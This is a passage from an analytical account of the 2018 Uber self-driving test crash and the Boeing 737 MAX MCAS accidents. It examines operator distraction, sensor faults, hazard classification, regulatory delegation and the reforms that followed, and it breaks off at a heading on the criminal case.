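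### Internal warnings and schedule pressure

Most of the evidence that managers received specific warnings, or were hurrying to meet a deadline, comes from press reports. In March 2018 the New York Times reported, citing company documents and unnamed sources, that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between operator interventions. It also reported that staff were preparing an April demonstration ride for the new chief executive, and that some employees had objected to having only one person in the car.

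In December 2018 The Information reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, had emailed executives five days before the crash. Miller warned that the cars were often damaged in collisions and that operators who repeatedly drove badly were rarely dismissed. The email is more specific evidence than the reports of pressure, because it concerned the supervision of operators, which the NTSB later found inadequate. Neither report shows that the demonstration ride led Uber to remove the second operator. Uber had made that change about five months before the crash, and its wish to run more cars is enough to explain it.

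If the figure of 13 miles between interventions is right, it also complicates the usual account of complacency. The test route was 11.2 miles long, so an operator might have had to intervene about once a loop. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had removed the second person because everything was going so well, but the press reports suggest that the cars needed help quite often. An operator could still have come to trust them on a familiar stretch of road where they had never made a serious mistake.

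### Who was to blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

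There is a good case for putting the operator first among the causes of the crash. Uber had told her not to use a phone, and she started streaming a television programme before she set off, so this was not a brief lapse of attention. If she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to prevent the crash. Research on vigilance explains why an operator's mind may wander, but she chose to stream the programme.

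But the NTSB also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If the effect is typical, an employer should plan for it, and the probable cause then describes what happened when Uber relied on a weak safeguard staffed by an ordinary person. Investigators using the Australian method would probably have listed both the operator's conduct and Uber's oversight, without ranking them.

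Uber had caught operators using phones before the crash. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida involving a partly automated Tesla, the NTSB had also recommended that carmakers find better ways to detect inattentive drivers and alert them. Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns that hindsight could make Uber's decisions look worse than they were, and notes that some researchers object to concentrating on the higher levels of an organisation. That caution has less force here because Uber already had evidence that its operators were using phones.

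Arizona contributed by requiring almost nothing of Uber. Companies could test cars with a person inside without applying for permission, whereas California required a permit and specialised training for operators. Someone reviewing an application might have asked how Uber would know whether its lone operators were watching the road, though an application would not have guaranteed safety.

Proving a crime requires stronger evidence than a safety finding does. The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, took the case because the local prosecutor had a possible conflict of interest, and in March 2019 she found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the programme and had been looking at work messages on her company phone. This differed from what she had told the NTSB. In July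 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Critics objected that the only person convicted had no say in the software, the staffing or the camera checks. That is a fair complaint about the overall result, but it does not show that the case against her was wrong. One person's conduct on one evening is easier to prosecute than a series of company decisions, none of which was clearly a crime. We can therefore infer little from the outcome about which safeguards most needed repair.

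### What changed afterwards

Uber changed how it supervised operators before it resumed testing on public roads.

| Measure | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Longest time driving | 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
| Camera facing the driver | Supervisors occasionally reviewed recordings | Chime and report to a supervisor after several seconds of looking away |
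| Ban on phones | Part of a booklet | Separate policy that each operator signed |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | Separate safety department |

The new camera addressed the weakness most directly, because it sounded an alarm when the operator looked away from the road. If the alarm sounded after three seconds, it would have gone off about three seconds before impact on the night of the crash, leaving her nearly two seconds to begin full braking. Seven times in the last three minutes, she also looked away long enough to set it off, so she and her supervisor would probably have had earlier warnings.

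In letters dated 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) issued six recommendations and asked for replies within 90 days. It asked the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require a safety report from every company testing automated cars and to evaluate the reports. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply to test them and to have experts review the applications. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle agencies to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

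At that point only 16 developers had sent NHTSA a voluntary report, while 62 held permits to test in California. Sumwalt told senators that the NTSB remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies running similar tests. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order gave NHTSA information after a crash, but the NTSB had asked it to examine the safeguards beforehand.

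Uber had expected to finish its safety management system by 2024. In December 2020 it agreed to sell the self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles.

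## How one sensor fault defeated several safeguards on the 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Uber's operator got a single alert, 0.2 seconds before the impact, whereas the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners got several warnings that began as they took off and continued for minutes, while software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board died, as did a diver recovering bodies from the Java Sea, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's investigation report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). On each flight, a false reading from one angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor caused both the warnings and the nose-down push.

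### What MCAS was for

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG. Boeing's tests showed that at a high angle of attack the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. As the aircraft approached a stall, the pilot would have felt the control column get lighter, which the certification rules do not allow. Boeing dealt with this partly by adding the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It also made the MAX handle so much like the NG that pilots would not need simulator training, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on Lion Air 610 by Indonesia's transport safety committee.

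MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up and the AOA reading was above a threshold that depended on speed. It moved the stabiliser by 0.81° in three seconds, or 0.27° per second. At low speed it could move it by as much as 2.5° at a time, which took

2.5 / 0.27 = about 9 seconds

The flight recorders show that the first activation lasted about 10 seconds on the Lion Air flight and 9 seconds on the Ethiopian one. The stabiliser could move only 4.2° nose-down from level, so two full activations without correction were enough to reach the limit. Pilots normally raise the nose by pulling the column, which moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser. Once the stabiliser was far enough out of position, the elevators could no longer hold the nose up.

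Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. Boeing assumed that they would keep trimming until the aircraft was back in balance, so the software reset itself whenever they used the switches. If the AOA reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again. In a real manoeuvre the angle would soon have fallen, and MCAS would have returned the stabiliser to its original position. A faulty sensor could go on giving a high reading for the whole flight. Suppose, to use invented figures, that MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5° and the pilot trims back 1.5° each time. After four rounds the stabiliser is

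4 × (2.5 − 1.5) = 4°

further nose-down, although the pilot has responded every time. A pilot who never touched the switches would have had to deal with only one activation.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column activated a switch that interrupted any electric command to trim the nose down. MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing also had to change the switch to let MCAS override this safeguard. Pulling back, a pilot's instinctive reaction to a falling nose, therefore no longer stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser.

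### How its authority grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and limited it to moving the stabiliser 0.6° on each activation. It activated only when the angle of attack was high and the aircraft was also under extra g-force, as it is in such a turn. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to improve handling near a stall. Air presses less hard on the tail of a slow aircraft, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, because an aircraft can approach a stall slowly without any extra g-force.

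The load-factor trigger had been a diverse safeguard, because it relied on accelerometers, not the angle-of-attack (AOA) vanes. Neither crashed aircraft was in a tight turn when MCAS first activated, so if the software had still required a high load factor, the false AOA reading alone would not have set it off. The revision that removed this protection also quadrupled how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.

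### Where the reading went

The MAX has an angle-of-attack (AOA) vane on each side of its nose. Inside each sensor, two devices called resolvers measure the vane's position separately and send it to different computers. This guards against the failure of one resolver, but not against a damaged vane or an error in setting up both resolvers.

| Path from the left sensor | Effect of a false high reading |
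|---|---|
| Stall-warning computer | The captain's stick shaker vibrated both control columns |
| Air data unit, then flight-control computer | MCAS pushed the nose down |
| Air data unit, then captain's display | Airspeed and altitude were too low, setting off the IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE alerts |
| Elevator feel system | The force on the column changed, and the FEEL DIFF PRESS light came on |

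The airspeed and altitude were wrong because the air data unit calculates them from air pressure and uses the angle of attack to correct for airflow around the fuselage. The alerts appeared when the airspeeds on the two pilots' displays differed by more than 5 knots, or the altitudes by more than 200 feet, for more than five seconds.

The right-hand sensor gave believable readings on both accident flights, but MCAS did not use them. Only one of the two flight-control computers ran MCAS on any flight, and it used the sensor on its own side. The computers took turns from flight to flight, beginning with the left one after power-up. In simulator tests, investigators put a false reading on the side the active computer was not using. They expected MCAS not to activate, but a stick shaker and both disagreement alerts still came on.

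Boeing counted on the pilots to correct any unwanted movement of the stabiliser, which made them the main safeguard against an MCAS failure. But the fault that moved the stabiliser also made them less able to respond, because it shook their controls and gave them conflicting speeds and altitudes. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) points out that such alerts add to pilots' workload and make it harder to choose the right procedure.

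### The alert that did not appear

Another message, AOA DISAGREE, should have come on when the two vanes differed by at least 10° for ten seconds. Boeing had specified it for every MAX, as for new NG aircraft. However, the supplier's software linked the message to an optional AOA gauge, which only about 20 per cent of airlines had chosen. The message could not appear on other aircraft, including Lion Air's. Boeing discovered this in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

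The AOA DISAGREE alert would have pointed to the sensor as the source of the conflicting warnings, though it would not have shown a crew how to stop MCAS. Boeing argued that the alert gave only supplementary information, and its checklist for the alert did not require pilots to do anything. KNKT concluded that the alert's absence also hampered the mechanics. The repair procedure for AOA DISAGREE included a check of the sensor's readings. The procedures for the two alerts that did appear called only for a visual inspection, which could not have revealed a wrong setting.

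### A replacement with a 21° error

The trouble on Lion Air's aircraft began with a different fault. From 26 October, airspeed and altitude repeatedly disappeared from the captain's display. The left AOA sensor had a broken connection that opened in the cold, so the problem came and went, and the aircraft passed tests on the ground. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the sensor, which fixed the original fault, but the new sensor read about 21° too high.

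Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had rebuilt the replacement sensor in 2017. The company used a measuring instrument that could show either the true angle or the angle relative to a chosen starting point. Investigators calibrated a similar sensor with the instrument in relative mode and deliberately introduced an error of 25°. Both of the sensor's resolvers acquired the same error, and the sensor still passed its final tests because those tests used the same instrument in the same mode. KNKT concluded that this was most likely how the 21° error had arisen. Xtra had no written instructions for using the instrument, which the FAA had accepted as equivalent to the recommended one.

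The check after installation should have caught the error if it was done properly. Denpasar did not have the recommended test equipment, so the engineer had to use an approved alternative, moving the vane to three positions and reading the angles on a computer. He said that the results were satisfactory but did not record them, although the maintenance company's procedures required it. He gave investigators photographs of the test, but they established that the pictures of the computer came from another aircraft. When the NTSB and Boeing tried the same check on a sensor with a 33° error, the computer showed values far outside the limits. KNKT could not determine whether the engineer had done the check properly.

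### The flight that landed

That evening the aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta as Lion Air flight 43. The captain's stick shaker started just after take-off and continued until landing, about 96 minutes later. He handed control to the first officer, then checked both pilots' displays against the standby instruments and concluded that his own was wrong.

A third Lion Air pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain noticed that the stabiliser kept moving nose-down without pilot input, and treated it as a runaway stabiliser, a fault pilots train for. He set the two stabiliser cutout switches to CUTOUT, which removed power from the trim motor. When he restored power, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand for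 the rest of the flight. They had taken about 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to find the solution.

According to KNKT, the captain diagnosed the problem, though it helped to have a third pilot watching while the captain looked for a checklist. Early press reports had credited the third pilot with the rescue. The engineer had also told the captain about the earlier faults and the new sensor, which may have made him more willing to distrust his own display.

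The crew continued to Jakarta because none of the three checklists they had used told them to land at the nearest suitable airport. KNKT called this decision "highly unusual". After landing, the captain recorded the airspeed and altitude alerts and the FEEL DIFF PRESS light in the aircraft's log. He left out the stick shaker, which he thought the other faults had caused, and did not mention the runaway stabiliser or the cutout switches. The switches were back in their normal position, so the mechanics could not tell from them that the crew had used them.

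The mechanic in Jakarta flushed the pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. The captain had also written in an electronic safety report to the airline that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction". The safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 a.m., two hours after the next flight crashed.

### Lion Air 610

The aircraft left Jakarta at 6:20 a.m. with 189 people on board and a different crew. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the previous day's faults. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the airspeed and altitude alerts followed. The first officer asked the controller what altitude the radar showed, but the radar displayed the altitude that the aircraft was transmitting, so the controller's answer could not serve as an independent check.

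MCAS first activated when the flaps were fully up, and it ran for about ten seconds. The crew soon lowered the flaps again, which prevented MCAS from acting for almost two minutes. They then raised the flaps, without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed. They had no way of knowing that lowering the flaps disabled MCAS, because neither their manuals nor their training mentioned the system.

Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it with the trim switches each time and roughly held his altitude. Meanwhile, the first officer worked through the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which had taken him some time to find, and answered a controller who gave the flight eight changes of heading. The crew had reported a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency. The captain never said how much he was having to trim. At 6:30:48 he asked the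 first officer to take over.

| Local time | Stabiliser movement | Trim position afterwards (units) | First officer's pull on the column (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | Automatic, nose-down for 8 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 6:31:08 | First officer, nose-up for 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 6:31:15 | MCAS for about 3 seconds, then first officer for 1 second | 2.9 | 65 |
| 6:31:19 | First officer, nose-up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
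| 6:31:27 | MCAS for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 |
| 6:31:36 | First officer, nose-up for 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 |
| 6:31:46 | First officer, nose-up for 2 seconds | | |
| 6:31:53 | MCAS until the recording ended | | |

One unit on this scale is one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down. The captain had kept control by keeping the trim above 5 units. In the last minute, the first officer trimmed nose-up for a total of 10 seconds, while the automatic system trimmed nose-down for about 24 seconds. The force on the column reached 103 pounds (about 47 kg), well above the 75 pounds that US rules allow for a short two-handed pull.

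The first officer's training records contain several remarks about difficulty with aircraft handling, and KNKT criticised how the two pilots worked together. But when he took over, the aircraft was nearly in balance, and his colleague had not told him what was keeping it that way. He probably did not recognise the stabiliser as the problem. A runaway stabiliser normally moves continuously, whereas this one stopped whenever a pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later. The stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheels, which turn beside the pilots' seats whenever the stabiliser moves.

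### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the MAX flight manual. The change added a description of the effects of a false AOA reading and an instruction for pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there.

When Ethiopian 302 took off four months later, its left AOA reading jumped to 74.5°, 59.2° higher than the right. The stick shaker and the disagreement alerts came on. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for nine seconds, and the captain trimmed back only part of the way. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS acted again. This time he reversed the whole movement, but the stabiliser was still too far nose-down from the first activation. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and used them, and the stabiliser did not move when MCAS issued another command.

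Cutting the power stopped MCAS but left the aircraft out of balance, with the trim wheels as the only way to correct it. These move the stabiliser through cables and a long screw, and they are hard to turn when the air is pressing strongly on the tail. Pulling the column back to stop the nose falling added to that load. The engines were also still close to take-off power, and the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Other things being equal, the load grows with the square of the speed, so accelerating from 250 to 340 knots multiplies it by

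(340 / 250)² = about 1.8

The crew found that manual trim was not working. Manuals for early 737s had described a workaround in which the pilots briefly let the nose drop to take the load off the tail, turned the trim wheels and then pulled up again. The aircraft lost height during this manoeuvre, and Ethiopian 302 had little to spare. On the 737 NG, pilots could also cut off the automatic trim alone and keep their own electric trim, but on the MAX either cutout switch disabled both.

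The recorder shows that the pilots made two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact. These moved the stabiliser, so the switches were no longer at CUTOUT. Restoring the power went against the new instructions, but it was the only quick way left to raise the nose. The inputs were too short to help much. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

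### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) published its final report in December 2022. The bureau blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB and France's BEA, which took part in the investigation, accepted that MCAS had played a central role, but they objected to what the bureau wrote about the sensor and what it left out about the pilots. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its comments itself because the EAIB had not included them.

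The EAIB attributed the false reading to electrical faults that had existed since the aircraft was built and had made the sensor's heater fail. The NTSB replied that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off, and that the EAIB had omitted the evidence for this. The EAIB had searched for signs of a bird and found none. But according to *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302*, an article on the aviation safety blog Fear of Landing, the NTSB answered that the search took place eight days after the crash and left out the area around taxiway D, which the aircraft was passing over when the reading jumped.

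The NTSB's explanation is more convincing. A vane that has just broken off would be expected to produce a sudden jump to an impossible angle, and losing the vane could also explain the heater fault, because the heater warms the vane. This explanation does little to excuse Boeing. Birds often hit aircraft near airports, so designers should expect an AOA vane to break off now and then, and on the MAX that was enough to set off MCAS.

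The argument about the pilots is harder to settle. The BEA thought their actions and teamwork had contributed, and a passage quoted in Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* stresses the part of the flight before MCAS first activated. The pilots had engaged the autopilot despite the stick shaker and left the engines near take-off power. The NTSB also called it misleading to say that crews had lacked information about MCAS, since Boeing had sent that information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had mattered even more than the design.

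The thrust mattered, because a slower aircraft would have been easier to trim by hand, and other pilots learn less from a report that passes over it. But ranking the crew's errors above the design as a cause goes too far. Without MCAS, the same pilots making the same mistakes would have had to deal with a stick shaker and unreliable airspeed, but nothing would have pushed the nose down. The NTSB itself had found in 2019 that the crews of all three flights, including the one that landed safely, had not responded as Boeing assumed they would.

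### The redesign

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. The new software compares the two AOA sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5°. MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and the limit on how far it can move the stabiliser always leaves the pilots able to hold the nose up with the column alone. Boeing also made the AOA DISAGREE alert work on every aircraft, and pilots must now train in a simulator.

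The two vanes' readings differed by about 21° and 59° on the accident flights, far above the new threshold, so the comparison alone would have kept MCAS from acting on the false readings. The other two changes would help if the comparison failed to detect a fault, for example if both vanes froze at the same angle, as two of the three did on the XL Airways flight at Perpignan.

Critics object that with only two sensors the computer still cannot use a majority vote to find the faulty one. This matters little for MCAS, because the aircraft can fly safely without it and the computer can switch it off whenever the sensors disagree. The objection is stronger for the other effects of a bad sensor. One faulty vane can still set off a stick shaker and corrupt one pilot's airspeed and altitude readings, and the crew still has to work out which side is correct.

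European regulators let the MAX return to service in January 2021 but asked Boeing to develop a third source of AOA data, calculated from other measurements. They also allowed pilots to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, as the crew of an earlier Boeing had done on their own initiative. In December 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring Boeing to add an improved AOA system and a way to silence false stall warnings, first on the new MAX 10 and later on MAXs already in service.

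## Why Boeing's and the regulator's reviews did not catch the 737 MAX fault

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. During those years, Boeing employees asked whether one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could set off MCAS and whether it was dangerous for MCAS to act repeatedly. On the accident flights, one faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly. Boeing kept the design largely because it expected pilots to correct any unwanted movement of the stabiliser, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to challenge that assumption.

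### How a hazard's grade sets the requirements

Before the FAA certifies an airliner, the manufacturer has to show that the more dangerous a failure is, the less likely it is to happen. Engineers list the ways each system could fail and grade each failure by its effect. The grade determines how reliable the equipment must be. The table gives the limits the industry normally uses and how often each limit would allow a failure in a fleet that flew one million hours a year.

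| Grade | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | In the example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control, or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times a year |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, possibly a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | Once in 10 years |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft or many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | Once in 1,000 years |

A catastrophic hazard must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is. No such rule applies to a major hazard, so a manufacturer can rely on one sensor if it is reliable enough. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an AOA sensor gives a false high reading once in a million flight hours. It easily meets the limit for a major hazard but fails ten times too often for a hazardous one. If MCAS needed high readings from two sensors that failed independently, the chance of a false activation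 would be

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 1 trillion

which is far below even the catastrophic limit.

According to the NTSB, Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond had made reliance on a single sensor seem acceptable. Because the hazard classification was wrong, Boeing's engineers could meet every requirement that followed from it and still produce a dangerous design.

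### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing told the NTSB that it assessed flight controls on all its models using the same assumptions. Four of them concerned the response to a failure:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it does not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve any heavy force on the controls, for example by trimming.
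- A trained crew follows the procedures it has memorised for the failure.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. They suit a fault that a pilot only has to correct once. More than 20 times, the captain of Lion Air 610 did what the third assumption required, but the fault kept coming back.

Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and could feel the column getting heavier. But the engineers did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, so the pilots had no stick shaker or conflicting airspeeds to deal with. Boeing explained that it was testing the response to MCAS regardless of what had triggered it.

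After Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016, pilots repeated the assessment in a motion simulator and the grade stayed the same. But according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not analyse which single or combined failures could trigger the revised system.

Testing the response separately from the cause makes sense only if the cause does not affect the pilot. Take the same invented sensor, and suppose that pilots fail to recover from an unwanted activation once in 1,000 times. The chance of a crash per flight hour is

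1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1 billion

which just meets the catastrophic limit. In reality, two of the three crews who faced the fault crashed. Three flights are too few to establish a rate, but if two-thirds were typical, the result would be

1/1,000,000 × 2/3 = 1 in 1.5 million

or more than 600 times as often. The first calculation holds only if the pilots' response is independent of the sensor, and it was not.

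A system called EICAS, common on new airliner types since 1982, displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The FAA allowed Boeing to leave it off the MAX after the company argued that adding it would be impractical and expensive. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought EICAS might have reduced the confusion on both accident flights. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could cause before assuming pilots would respond correctly. It also wanted the FAA to develop standards for systems that show pilots the most urgent action.

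### Warnings inside Boeing

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the test result in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018. No rule required Boeing to share it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and the committee found no evidence that it had.

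One test is weak evidence about pilots in general, and this one took place more than three years before Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The committee also describes the result in a footnote as a finding that a reaction time above 10 seconds could be catastrophic, so the pilot may have had trouble recognising the fault or may have been testing the effect of a slow response. Either way, Boeing knew that a few seconds' delay could turn a major hazard into a catastrophic one. It could have tested ordinary airline pilots, with all the alerts sounding, to learn how many would react in time.

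Employees raised the other weaknesses too. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot's trimming, an employee again raised the effect of faulty AOA readings, but colleagues discounted the concern. An engineer separately asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that pilots fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is close to what happened on Lion Air 610.

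Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, had approved the extension of MCAS to low speeds that March. He told the committee's staff that he had not known then that MCAS used one sensor, that it could act repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. Each of these facts was known to someone else at Boeing. Teal had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

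### Delegation and fragmented information

The FAA does not have enough specialists to check every part of an airliner itself, and US law allows it to delegate some of the work. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives checked designs against FAA requirements on the agency's behalf. An FAA office oversaw them and kept some decisions for itself.

After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led the team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that none of the certification documents Boeing submitted evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The information was spread across many documents, and Boeing had not updated some of them as the design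 changed. The FAA therefore had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. The FAA office also had too few engineers, and some had little experience of important parts of the design.

The rules for modified aircraft made this worse. Because the MAX was a version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, Boeing had to reassess only the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, which did not require anyone to examine how all the changes worked together.

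Some of the gaps came from choices about what to emphasise. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the minutes, if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers had approved a more powerful MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

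The Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that delegation, with enough oversight, "does not in itself compromise safety". Most aviation authorities delegate, which gives them access to expertise they lack. In January 2020, a special committee set up through an FAA advisory body went further, concluding that the delegation system was effective and that the government should improve it rather than dismantle it.

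That is a sound defence of delegation in general, but on the MAX the oversight was missing. The FAA's review was supposed to catch mistakes that Boeing had missed, yet it depended on Boeing for its information and for many of the people doing the checks. At least four authorised representatives knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. FAA engineers in their place might have missed the problem too, unless they had received complete information instead of the same fragmented documents.

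### Did schedule and cost pressure cause it all?

A report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure listed production pressure first among five themes of the committee's investigation. Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the 737 NG to the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX delivered to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options for 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

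There were other signs of pressure. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from tests of the aircraft's electronics to save money. Of the authorised representatives who answered a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent reported "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of such pressure.

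Keith Leverkuhn, who ran Boeing's MAX programme, called the countdown clock an "excitement generator" and said that managers wanted people to be thorough as well as meet the schedule. The clock counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight, not to certification. Boeing and the FAA also maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The NTSB's findings largely support them on the assumptions about pilots. The committee replied that the rules were at fault if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

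Pressure of this kind is also common. Every airliner programme has a deadline and a budget, and NASA was behind schedule for years before it lost Challenger. Suppose that investigators would find schedule pressure in every programme that ended in such an accident and in 95 per cent of those that did not. Finding it then makes an accident only

1 / 0.95 = 1.05 times

as likely relative to no accident, which is almost no evidence. A better test is to take each safeguard separately and ask whether pressure changed a particular decision, and whether the safeguard would probably have held otherwise. The table applies the first part of that test.

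| Safeguard | Evidence that cost or schedule weakened it |
|---|---|
| Pilot training and manuals | Strong: avoiding simulator training was a design objective with a price attached |
| FAA review of MCAS | Strong: Boeing played down MCAS partly to limit certification work |
| EICAS | Strong: expense was part of Boeing's argument for leaving it out |
| Cross-checking of sensors | Indirect: managers rejected a computed airspeed indicator over cost and training |
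| Simulator tests of MCAS | Weak: Boeing made the same assumptions on all its models |
| AOA DISAGREE alert | Weak: Boeing tested the faulty software in 2015 and missed the error |
| Checks on Lion Air's replacement sensor | None: a repair company and an airline's mechanics did this work |

Pressure therefore cannot explain every failure. There is much stronger evidence that it limited what pilots and the FAA learned about MCAS, because the contract and the minutes show both the motive and the decision. It is harder to show that simulator training would have saved the flights, because the training would have needed to include a false AOA reading, which Boeing had left out of its own tests. It would probably have made more difference if the FAA had understood MCAS, because it could have challenged the grade and required a second sensor.

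Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the MAX factory, gave the committee evidence of problems there, but these cannot explain why the reviews missed the fault in MCAS. In June 2018 he warned a senior manager that pressure to build aircraft faster was harming quality, and wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". The FAA had certified the design more than a year earlier.

### New rules for certification

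In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and gives the agency more control over who may act on its behalf. The FAA must also validate a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating certain critical work. The act set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew alerting system. In December 2022 Congress lifted that deadline for the MAX 7 and MAX 10 in a law that also required improvements to the MAX's angle-of-attack system.

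The FAA followed with a rule on system safety assessments in August 2024. For new designs, the rule writes the three hazard grades into the regulation and explicitly prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. It also tightens the requirements for faults that can stay hidden until a second failure occurs, such as the loss of power to Northwest 255's take-off warning. But a manufacturer may still rely on one sensor if it grades the hazard as major, so the rule alone would not have stopped Boeing's original mistake. The 2020 requirement to check assumptions about pilots addresses that mistake more directly.

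### The criminal case

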